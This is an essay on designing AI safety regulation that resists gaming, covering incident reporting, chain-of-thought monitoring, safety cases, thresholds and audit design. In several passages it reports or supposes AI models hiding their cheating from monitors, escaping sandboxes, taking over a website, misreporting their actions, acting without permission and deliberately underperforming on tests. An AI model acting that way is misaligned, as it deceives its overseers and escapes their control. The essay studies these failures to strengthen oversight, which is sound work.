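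A regulator shouldn't rely on d′ alone, because it doesn't show whether the cutoff for refusing is in the right place. Many needless refusals may be acceptable for questions about biological weapons, but they could do real harm for questions about medicines. The regulator can set a minimum refusal rate for dangerous requests and a maximum for harmless ones, with different values for different subjects. It should also grade answers on the information they provide rather than their phrasing. Otherwise, an answer that apologises but still gives dangerous instructions could count as a refusal.

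### Incidents and reports of incidents

A regulator can also count incidents that happen while AI systems are in use, but the count depends on both how many happen and what share of them developers report. If a developer has 100 incidents in one year and reports 20 percent of them, the regulator counts 20. If it has 80 the next year and reports 50 percent, the regulator counts 40, twice as many, even though incidents fell by a fifth. If the regulator charged a fixed fine for each report, the developer would pay twice as much after becoming safer and more honest.

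Such a fine gives developers a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason not to report them, and not reporting is usually cheaper. Let R be what a report costs a developer in fines, lawsuits and bad publicity, C the penalty for concealing an incident, and q the chance that the regulator finds out. A developer that cares only about money will report when

R < q × C.

If reporting an incident costs a developer $1 million and the regulator discovers one concealed incident in ten, the penalty for concealment has to exceed $10 million to make reporting cheaper on average. The regulator can strengthen the incentive to report by raising the penalty, discovering more of the concealed incidents or making reports less expensive.

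Recent events may have made reporting incidents look riskier to developers. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT. Zvi Mowshowitz links the request to tens of thousands of incidents involving OpenAI's systems in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Failing to disclose incidents is also risky. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials had known about this for weeks without disclosing it, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI has since called for national rules on incident reporting.

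American aviation reduces the personal risk of reporting safety problems. Since the 1970s, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. People choose whether to report, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of dangerous events. The reports are useful because they show how things go wrong, including in near misses.

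California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers that fail to report face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the deadline for a first report ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. Both sets of rules raise C, as defined above. California also lowers R a little by exempting the reports from public-records requests, but neither system offers the protection from penalties that pilots get. Both concentrate on serious harm, so they may not capture many near misses.

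Aviation's scheme would need changes before it suited AI companies, because a company may profit from the shortcut that caused an incident, while a pilot gains nothing by flying at the wrong altitude. A regulator could protect companies that promptly report near misses, but keep them liable for actual harm and for failing to fix a fault they had already reported.

It can also estimate how many incidents developers leave out. In the second year of the example, the developer reported 40 incidents. Suppose customers, journalists and security researchers independently found 20, and 10 of those were among the developer's 40. The developer then reported half of what outsiders found. If it also reported half of all other incidents, there were 80. Ecologists estimate wild animal populations in much the same way. The estimate will probably be too low, because the developer and the outsiders are both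 likely to notice the most conspicuous incidents.

The definition of an incident also affects the count. Mowshowitz wants companies to count any attempt by a model to misbehave, even if a safeguard stops it. This would give earlier warning, but a company that improved its monitoring would find more attempts, and its model would look worse. It is therefore safer to use such a count to prompt questions than to impose fines.

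### Keeping a safety signal out of training

Many recent models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer or act. Developers call this text the *chain of thought* and use automatic monitors to search it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

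A monitor that flags cheating when a model writes about it loses its value if developers train against the flags. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and writes about it in 90 cases, all of which the monitor flags. The developer then penalises the model for every flag. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing about it, so training reinforces both. Afterwards the model might cheat on 60 tasks and write about it in three. Flags have fallen by 97 percent, but cheating has fallen by only 40 percent. The model is safer than before, but the monitor now misses 57 cases instead of 10, so nobody can use it to tell how safe the model is.

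The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published in September 2026, include a rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This keeps the reasoning as a separate source of evidence, much like an audit measure in schools, while the graders can still penalise the model for what it does.

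Developers can easily break this rule by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's account of how some graders had seen the chain of thought during the training of recent models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found little sign of damage in these cases. But OpenAI expects that enough pressure of this kind would make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. A regulator that relies on the chain of thought should therefore ask for records of what each grader received.

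Developers can also put pressure on a signal without showing it to a grader. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, it may have picked the version that reveals least. Choosing among ten versions applies far less pressure than millions of small adjustments during training, but the pressure grows with each round of selection. A less risky way to act on a monitor's findings is to fix the cause. OpenAI's guidelines recommend finding and repairing training tasks that a model can pass by cheating. This removes an opportunity to cheat without rewarding the model for hiding its cheating.

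### How a safety case works

Each of these numbers leaves out something the regulator needs to know. A *safety case* is meant to bring all the evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and presents safety cases as one way to do this.

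A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this training run will not cause serious harm outside the company". Its author then breaks that claim into smaller ones that would together make it true. In this example, the smaller claims might be that the model can't get out of its *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and that if it does, monitors will raise the alarm and staff will stop it in time. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as the results of deliberate attempts to break out. The author also has to explain why the smaller claims are enough to support the main one.

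That last step can reveal a problem that separate scores would not show. If the sandbox, the monitors and the staff each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together in one escape attempt in 1,000. But if 2 percent of attempts give the model control of the computer that runs both the sandbox and the monitors, the overall failure rate is about 2.1 percent, 21 times as high, even though the three scores are the same. In a safety case, the developer must state that the failures are independent, and a reviewer can then challenge that claim.

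OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. The document has to cover the training itself, the sandbox and the monitoring. Another employee looks for flaws in the argument, writes a dissent and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to reply. The document then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If staff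 don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

The proposal covers training but not later use. Its scope also depends on who decides which runs count. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company already wrote safety cases before frontier runs that it expected "to significantly increase capability", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. If a law used that wording, a developer could avoid writing a safety case by forecasting a small gain in capability. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes slowing its releases.

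Anthropic had moved away from fixed levels earlier in the year. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required particular safeguards at each capability level, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the danger from its models and its safeguards against that danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives the company's main reason for the change: catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Anthropic says that since April, a trust that oversees the company has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers.

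### Rules and judgement

The strongest argument for relying on judgement is that nobody yet knows which numbers to set. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature rules could be badly designed, but also that mature research on AI risks could easily take decades. He suggested that companies publish rough commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. Critics should then judge a commitment less by its rigour than by how often the company revises it and whether those revisions settle the questions left open.

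People using judgement can also respond to a problem that a fixed rule doesn't mention. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. A law written a year earlier might well have set no standard for the second. But OpenAI made this decision after a series of embarrassing incidents, so the decision is weak evidence of what a developer would do under less scrutiny.

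Fixed rules have the advantage that companies know what they must do. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a blog post from June 2026, argues that the American government had in effect begun to license frontier models without a stated standard, so developers couldn't know what would satisfy officials, who didn't seem to know either. The post predicts that officials will refuse every request for a public release until a standard exists. Unclear rules may reduce gaming, but they give developers little idea of which safety work would earn approval.

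Developers who do the judging themselves may be too lenient. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental principle and objects that the new version broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. His criticism is fair, but the episode also shows the weakness of a voluntary rule. Anthropic's promise to pause was about as firm as such promises get, and the company still withdrew it when it judged the burden too great.

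### The Nimrod safety case

Developers can also game a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2009) investigated the accident for the British government in *The Nimrod Review*. He found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

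The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of Haddon-Cave's review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. But engineers had modified the aircraft during those years, including for refuelling in the air, and each change could introduce risks that earlier flights gave no evidence about. Years of safe use of an older AI model would be similarly weak evidence about a new one.

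Most of the people involved may not have intended to deceive anyone. They were still gaming the requirement in the sense used here, because they completed the required document without making the aircraft safer. The document may even have done harm, as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* points out that it gave people a false sense of security and took resources away from keeping the aircraft safe.

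Haddon-Cave recommended renaming "safety cases" as "risk cases". *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK's military aviation regulator, the MAA, records that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected this one. A new name wouldn't have saved the aircraft, but he had identified a real problem, which is that someone whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

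Adversarial review gives someone else the task of showing that the system is unsafe. The Nimrod's safety case failed despite an independent adviser, so a reviewer also needs time, access to the evidence and a reason to find faults. OpenAI's dissent report is a step in this direction, but its author works for the same company and may not want to delay a colleague's project. Mowshowitz notes that only senior managers have vetoes, and would like board members and technical staff to have them too. Outside assessors, who began work at OpenAI in November 2026, have less to lose by objecting.

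It also helps to state in advance what would refute a safety case. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of those assessors, is testing four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would refute that claim. By contrast, the Nimrod's 30 years of flying could support almost any conclusion about its safety. OpenAI's guidelines require a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. A regulator could make the pause automatic, so that the developer can't explain the problem away.

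The conditions for suspending a safety case are fixed rules, even though the safety case itself is a judgement, and they have some of the weaknesses of other fixed rules. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that any list of warning signs for advanced AI will be incomplete, because such systems may fail in ways nobody could have predicted. A safety case can allow for this by including a general condition that any serious unforeseen incident will suspend it. Developers could still avoid triggering the conditions by not looking for problems, so the safety case should also state what share of planted attacks the monitors must catch. A result below that share should suspend the safety case, just as an escape would.

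## Designing a measure to withstand gaming

A regulator can find many of a measure's weaknesses before adopting it, when it is easier to change. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes ways to make a measure harder to game, such as using several measures at once, keeping parts of them secret and leaving some details to chance. Most of these options make the measure less fair, harder to understand or slower to give feedback. Manheim thinks public authorities must be fairer than private firms, so a method that works for a company's bonus scheme may be too unfair to use in a law.

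### Gaming the draft first

*Pre-gaming* means imagining how someone would game a proposed measure, then revising the measure before it takes effect. Manheim relates this to the *pre-mortem*, an exercise in which a team assumes its project has failed and works out why.

Suppose a draft rule requires an outside audit of any developer that reports more than 20 incidents a year. People who know the industry would soon notice that a developer with 40 incidents could avoid the audit by combining related ones into 15 reports, adopting a narrower definition of an incident or shrinking the team that looks for them. Combining reports takes almost no effort and makes nobody safer. The regulator could count affected users instead of reports.

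For each way a developer could lower the measure, the regulator should ask how much it would cost the developer and whether it would also reduce the danger. If a required audit costs $2 million, a trick that costs $5 million is less urgent. The regulator should first address tricks that cost less than complying and leave the danger unchanged.

The officials who drafted a rule may not be the best people to find its faults. A regulator could give the draft to former employees of AI companies and offer a prize for the easiest way around it. It could also apply the draft to models from the past two years, which would show whether the rule misses any dangerous ones. But the developers of those models had no reason to game a rule that didn't exist, so a good result wouldn't show that the rule can withstand gaming.

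Pre-gaming can also make a rule too rigid. Manheim gives the example of a school that measures teachers by their hours in the classroom, which discourages them from preparing lessons. If the school also set hours for preparation and every other useful activity, teachers could no longer choose what would help their own pupils most. Similarly, a rule that lists ten methods of attacking a model would prevent some superficial testing, but it would also keep developers using those methods after someone had invented a better one.

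### Using several measures

When a measure covers only part of a goal, people put less effort into the rest, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts. Manheim therefore recommends measuring the neglected parts too, even roughly. For example, an AI regulator that scores models on refusing dangerous requests could add a simple measure of how well the developer protects the model from theft.

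Using several measures can also make gaming harder, depending on how the regulator combines them. Suppose a law imposes a duty when a model meets either of two triggers. A developer has a 0.3 chance of staying under the first and a 0.4 chance of staying under the second without making its model less dangerous. If the attempts are independent, the developer avoids the duty with a chance of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. But if whatever defeats the first trigger always defeats the second, the chance is 0.3, the same as with the first trigger alone.

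Two hacking tests that a developer runs itself are likely to fail together, because a half-hearted effort lowers both scores. A hacking test and a count of computing operations are less likely to fail together, because they depend on different records and staff. Manheim similarly argues that examining pupils in more subjects does not stop cheating if they can cheat in every exam.

The law could instead impose the duty only when a model exceeds both triggers. The developer then needs to stay under just one of them, and if its attempts are independent, its chance of avoiding the duty rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with both a large training run and high revenue. This design is reasonable if the aim is to spare small companies.

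The logic is reversed for tests that a model has to pass. If the model must pass all of them, the developer has to game every test that the model would otherwise fail, but if passing any one is enough, the developer will choose the easiest test.

Strict combinations produce more false alarms. If each of two triggers wrongly catches 5 percent of harmless models, and the errors are independent, together they catch

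1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent.

With five such triggers, the figure is about 23 percent. A regulator could keep the total near 5 percent by using two triggers that each give a false alarm only 2.5 percent of the time, but it would have to raise their thresholds and would miss more dangerous models. The regulator also has to work out how developers could game each additional measure, and developers have to understand every measure.

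### Separate limits or one score

If a regulator adds several measures into a single score, the result is easy to publish and compare, but a developer can offset a serious weakness with strength elsewhere.

Suppose a regulator averages a model's scores for security, honesty and refusing misuse, and requires 80 out of 100. A model that scores 80 on every measure would pass, but so would one that scores 100, 100 and 40. A separate minimum of 70 on each measure would pass the first model and fail the second. Replacing the average with the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores' product, can also help because it gives the uneven model about 74. But a developer could still raise that figure by improving whichever score was easiest to improve.

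*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues against combining safety, robustness, fairness and interpretability into a single score. These qualities don't reliably rise together, so the total can hide a loss in one behind a gain in another and make people overconfident. The article instead recommends several measures that constrain one another. For an automated hiring system, these might be how accurately it picks suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether its results hold up with new applicants. Officials then have to decide openly how much they will give up on one measure to gain on another.

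When the weights in a total are published, everyone can also see which improvements earn the most points. In 2013, the magazine U.S. News ranked American law schools by reputation (40 percent), selectivity (25 percent), graduates' jobs (20 percent) and faculty resources (15 percent). *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how some schools responded by admitting fewer full-time students, so that the typical student would have better grades and test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figure.

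Overall rates can mislead even if nobody games them. Suppose developer A's model causes harm in 2 percent of high-risk uses and 0.1 percent of ordinary ones, while B's causes harm in 3 percent and 0.2 percent. A's model is safer in both settings. But if half of A's customers have high-risk uses and only a tenth of B's do, the overall rates are 1.05 percent for A and 0.48 percent for B. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Manheim cites it as a reason to keep results for different groups separate. A developer could also game its overall rate by giving its model away for harmless uses, which would lower the rate.

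Manheim nevertheless sees some advantages in totals. When officials disagree about which harms matter most, or don't know which measures affect safety, adding the measures up limits the damage any one bad measure can do. A total is therefore a sensible way to decide which developers to inspect first, where a mistake does little harm. Separate minimums are safer for deciding whether a model may go on sale.

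### Cliffs and slopes

Under French law, a firm with 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected body representing staff) and a health and safety committee, and report details of all its workers to the Labour Ministry. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found far more with 49 employees than with 50, an example of bunching.

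Normally the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. France had more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer just above, and at larger sizes the numbers followed the usual curve at a lower level. Garicano and colleagues inferred that the duties kept some firms at 49 employees and made firms above the threshold smaller than they would have been. They estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

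However, much of the bunching may have come from employers misreporting their size. Those figures came from tax returns, in which employers stated their own size. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated firm sizes from the payroll records that employers send to the social security system, and the peak at 49 disappeared. They concluded that many employers had understated their size to avoid the duties, with little risk of punishment, and that the duties probably cost less than Garicano and colleagues had estimated.

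If firms bunch below a threshold by really staying small, a regulator can change the threshold's shape. If they only claim to be small, it needs a better source of data, preferably one that someone relies on for another purpose. French payroll records are hard to falsify because they determine workers' pensions. An AI regulator could use a cloud company's invoices in the same way. It probably couldn't detect bunching from a chart, because only a handful of developers train the largest models and one run at 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations doesn't prove bunching. It would have to ask how large a run the developer had originally planned.

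Suppose a rule imposes duties costing $20 million on any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could save the whole $20 million by cutting 5 × 10²⁴ of them. If the cost instead rose evenly from zero at 5 × 10²⁵ operations to $20 million at 1.5 × 10²⁶, the same cut would save only $1 million.

The slope also has drawbacks. A developer at 7 × 10²⁵ operations would now pay $4 million instead of nothing, and every developer on the slope would have a small reason to trim its run. Some duties are also hard to divide, since half an inspection might miss an unlocked door. A regulator could compromise with several steps, for example by requiring notification at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, outside tests at 10²⁶ and full audits at 2 × 10²⁶. The burden would still jump at each step, but by less than it would at a single threshold.

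France also softened its threshold by measuring a firm's size over time. In 2015, a firm had to organise works council elections only if it had reached 50 employees in at least 12 of the previous 36 months. This spared firms that reached 50 only briefly, but it also let a firm employ 60 people for 11 of those months without having to hold elections. An AI regulator that used monthly users as a trigger would face the same trade-off.

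Firms may treat any limit as a target. Manheim prefers a fixed standard to a reward for the highest scores, but he also cites Steven Shorrock's observation that airlines responded to a cap on crews' working hours by scheduling crews as close to the cap as possible. If a regulator let models comply with up to 5 percent of dangerous requests, a developer at 2 percent might relax its safeguards until its model complied with 4 percent. The regulator should therefore choose a limit that would be acceptable even if every developer reached it.

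### Secret measures and late decisions

If developers know the goal but not the measure, they have to work on everything the regulator might examine. Secrecy is mainly a defence against adversarial failure, and its most obvious use in AI is to hide test questions.

Manheim warns that keeping a measure secret works less well over time. Each time a regulator announces results, developers can infer more about what it measured, and officials who want good results have a reason to drop hints. With AI tests, a developer running the model on its own computers can also see each question as it arrives, so the regulator must either use each question only once or test a copy of the model where the developer can't watch.

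Secrecy also makes a measure less fair and less trusted. Companies must be able to tell whether a law applies to them, so a secret trigger for legal duties would be hard to justify. A regulator can more easily defend a public rule that uses private test questions, especially if it publishes the subjects they cover and some examples.

A regulator can also decide part of a measure after seeing the results, which Manheim calls *post-hoc specification*. For example, it could announce eight tests and say that it will discard up to two if their questions turn out to have leaked. A developer that trains its model on leaked questions may then gain nothing. The measure stays simple, but developers have to wait longer for feedback, and officials could discard a test to help or hurt a particular company. Manheim suggests leaving only part of the measure undecided and having someone not directly involved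 make the decision.

### When to announce a check

The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes a calendar of the days when it will measure particles in the air. In the 2000s, many sites measured only one day in six, mainly to save money. According to the agency's 1993 estimates, a site cost about $21,000 a year on that schedule and $41,000 if it measured daily.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around sites that measured the air every sixth day. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when the previous month's pollution had been above the legal standard, and there was almost no gap when the air had recently been clean. Sites that measured every day had no gap, and the gap disappeared after a site closed. Zou also found that local authorities were about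 10 percent more likely on monitored days to issue a warning asking residents to drive less and save energy.

Pollution apparently fell on the monitored days without rising on the others, so the published schedule brought a small real improvement, but only one day in six. Measuring more often might solve most of the problem. At sites that measured one day in three, Zou found a gap between monitored and unmonitored days of less than 0.3 percent, too small to distinguish from chance.

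Keeping the dates secret can work less well than publishing them. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares the problem to catching speeding drivers. If there are too few police and the fines are too low, drivers who don't know where the police are will speed everywhere, but if the police announce which roads they will watch, drivers will at least slow down there.

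Suppose a company gains 10 each day it breaks a rule, and the regulator checks one day in six. If the fine is 100 and the checks are random, the expected fine for each violation is 100/6, or about 16.7, so the company obeys every day. If the company knows the schedule, it obeys only on the day of the check. If the fine is 50, the expected fine under random checks is about 8.3, so the company breaks the rule every day. With a known schedule, it would still obey one day in six, because breaking the rule on the day of the check would mean losing 50 to gain 10.

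In this example, random checks work when the fine is above 60. Below that, the regulator does better by announcing something about when it will check. It could name four of the six days and check each with an independent probability of one in four, which takes no more checks on average. With a fine of 50, the expected fine on each of those days is 12.5, which is enough to make the company obey on all four.

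| How the regulator chooses the days | Days obeyed out of six, fine of 50 | Days obeyed out of six, fine of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all six | 0 | 6 |
| One day on a published schedule | 1 | 1 |
| At random from four named days | 4 | 4 |

An AI regulator that requires developers to monitor the AI agents they use internally could decide how to check compliance based on the fines it can impose. If it can impose large fines, it should inspect the monitoring logs at random. If the law caps fines at a low level, the regulator should name the most dangerous systems and concentrate its checks on them.

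Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. When students find learning hard, a school should tell them exactly what the test will cover, because they might otherwise learn nothing. A small AI company with two safety engineers might give up on a broad list of possible tests but prepare properly for three named ones. A rich developer can prepare for the whole list, so the regulator has less reason to tell it which three to expect. But treating the two differently may look unfair, and the rich developer could easily find out from the small one which tests to expect.

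Random dates don't help if the company controls the instrument. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American air monitors for shutdowns when bad air was predictable, and found 14 metropolitan areas with groups of monitors that fitted this pattern. An AI developer could similarly claim that its logging had stopped working on the day of an incident. The regulator should treat unexplained gaps in the logs as failures, or have someone else keep a copy.

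### Uncertain weights

A regulator can also publish its measures but leave developers unsure how much each one will count. The idea dates back at least to 1830, when Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates would study everything if they couldn't predict which part the exam would cover.

Suppose a developer has ten months of staff time to spend on refusal training and security. Each month adds 1.1 points if spent on refusals or 1 point if spent on security, and only the developer knows that refusals are easier for it. If each point is worth 2, the developer will spend all ten months on refusals and earn 22, whereas dividing the time equally would earn 21.

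Now suppose a coin toss after the work is done decides which kind of point is worth 3 and which is worth 1. Working only on refusals earns either 33 or 11. Dividing the time equally earns 21.5 or 20.5. The average rewards are still 22 and 21, but a developer that dislikes risk will probably accept the lower average to avoid ending up with 11.

Ederer and colleagues analysed a model in which an agent knows which of two tasks is easier for it, but the principal doesn't. If the principal rewarded each task in proportion to its results, using weights the agent knew, it could not get both types of agent to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. Random weights could achieve this, but they exposed the agent to more risk, and the principal had to pay the agent for bearing it.

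Random weights were worth this drawback only if the agent disliked risk enough and the principal valued balanced effort. Their advantage was larger when the agent only slightly preferred one task. If the agent had no private information, some known set of weights always did better than random ones.

Large AI developers meet some of these conditions. They know far more than a regulator about which safety work is easy, and good refusals are worth much less if a thief can copy the model and remove them. But a rich company may be willing to gamble when the reward is modest, so uncertain weights will affect it only if a bad result would do it serious harm. Manheim adds that random weights can seem unfair, because they reward work out of proportion to its importance.

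A regulator could decide how often to inspect each AI developer by scoring its results with one of two sets of weights. The regulator would publish both sets in advance and draw one in public after developers had submitted their results. The draw would also keep officials from choosing weights that favoured a particular company.

### Judgement, and measures without consequences

Manheim also suggests combining numbers with human judgement, such as ratings by colleagues, because people can notice sloppy work that raises a score. Outside experts testing an AI model could record whether they got it to misbehave and rate how much effort that took. Developers might then try to please the experts instead of trying to fool the test. Experts' time is also expensive, and companies may consider a low rating unfair.

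A regulator can instead use a measure, such as a count of near misses, only for diagnosis, but the measure may soon be used for other purposes. Manheim describes a British reading test for young children that was useful for identifying those who needed help but soon became a way to judge schools and teachers. A law could prevent this by barring officials from using near-miss reports when deciding on fines.

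If none of these methods makes a measure good enough, the regulator can drop it. Manheim thinks introducing a mediocre measure too early is often far worse than waiting. This advice is sound when a measure would make developers neglect something more important, but it is less convincing when the alternative is to let each developer decide whether its own model is dangerous.

### A regulator drafts a trigger

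Suppose a regulator wants to place extra duties on developers of models that could seriously help someone launch cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids. The duties include security inspections and independent safety tests, and would cost a developer about $30 million a year. Before publishing each draft of the rule, officials ask a team of former AI engineers how a developer planning a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations would respond.

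The first draft applies the duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The engineers expect the developer to stop training at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and recover the lost ability by distilling a larger model that it keeps in-house. They estimate that this would cost $4 million, save the developer $26 million, and leave the model just as dangerous.

The officials add a hacking test that the developer runs itself, and apply the duties to any model that exceeds either 10²⁶ operations or a score of 50. The developer would probably cut the run as before and allow its model one attempt at each problem instead of ten, so that it scores 45. The engineers guess that a determined developer has a 0.6 chance of staying under the compute threshold and a 0.9 chance of staying under the test threshold. If the two are independent, adding the test only lowers the developer's chance of avoiding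 the duties from 0.6 to 0.54, because the developer controls the test.

A minister then asks for one simple number. The officials try averaging a model's compute, hacking score and number of users, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and imposing duties on models that average above 60. A dangerous model with 90 for compute, 80 for hacking and 5 for users averages about 58 and is exempt. A popular chatbot with 70, 20 and 100 averages about 63 and is covered. Developers would sell their best hacking models to a few large customers to keep the user score low, so the officials abandon the average.

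The next draft adds duties in steps. A developer that uses more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations only has to notify the regulator and hand over the model for testing, which costs about $1 million. Cutting a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations by more than half to avoid this would cost far more than it saved. Outside testers then run private questions on the model in several setups and keep the best result. A score above 40 triggers a security inspection costing $8 million, and a score above 60 triggers all the duties.

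The engineers estimate that the developer has a 0.1 chance of avoiding the compute filter and a 0.2 chance of deceiving the outside testers. The developer now needs only one of these to work, so its chance of escape is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The officials reduce this chance by giving themselves the power to test a model below the filter if they have evidence that it is dangerous.

A developer might respond to this draft by leaving material about hacking out of its training data, which the officials would welcome. It might also train the model to do badly on anything that resembles the test. The developer would save $30 million by getting a model that should score 65 to score 35.

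The officials consider retesting one model in five at random, with more time and further training to bring out hidden skills. The law limits the fine for deception to $50 million, so the expected fine would be at most $10 million, too little to deter a developer that would save $30 million by hiding skills. They decide instead to announce that they will retest every model that scores between 30 and 40. If the second test reliably exposes hidden skills, a developer that hid them to score in that range would lose $50 million to save $30 million. It could aim for a score of 29, but it would have to hide more of the model's ability, and the low score would look odd next to the model's results in ordinary programming.

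This version is less clear than the first, because a developer can no longer calculate in advance whether all the duties will apply. The officials publish the test subjects, sample questions and score thresholds, and let a developer appeal for a retest with new questions.

The developer's cheapest response may be to lobby the regulator while the rule is still a draft. If it expects its model to score 50, getting the first score threshold raised from 40 to 55 would save it $8 million a year. The officials should therefore write down which abilities worry them, and what score those abilities correspond to, before anyone works out which companies' models the threshold would cover.

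## Who does the measuring, and when a measure is revised or retired

Even a well-designed measure is of little use if the company being measured controls the people measuring it. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to have an outside firm measure their pollution each year and report it to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid these auditors. Before a trial of new rules began in 2009, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable.

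### The Gujarat trial

Under the old rules, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for filing a false report, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory tests at a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

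Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their trial covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from independent engineering colleges did *back-checks*, repeating one reading in five without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.

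In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also ran back-checks at factories under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. About 73 percent of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up readings. If factories had cleaned up just enough to comply, or officials had set the limit at a level most factories could just meet, the back-check readings would have bunched below the limit too.

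Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms. Some false reporting remained under the new rules, with 39 percent of auditors' particle readings still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of back-checks.

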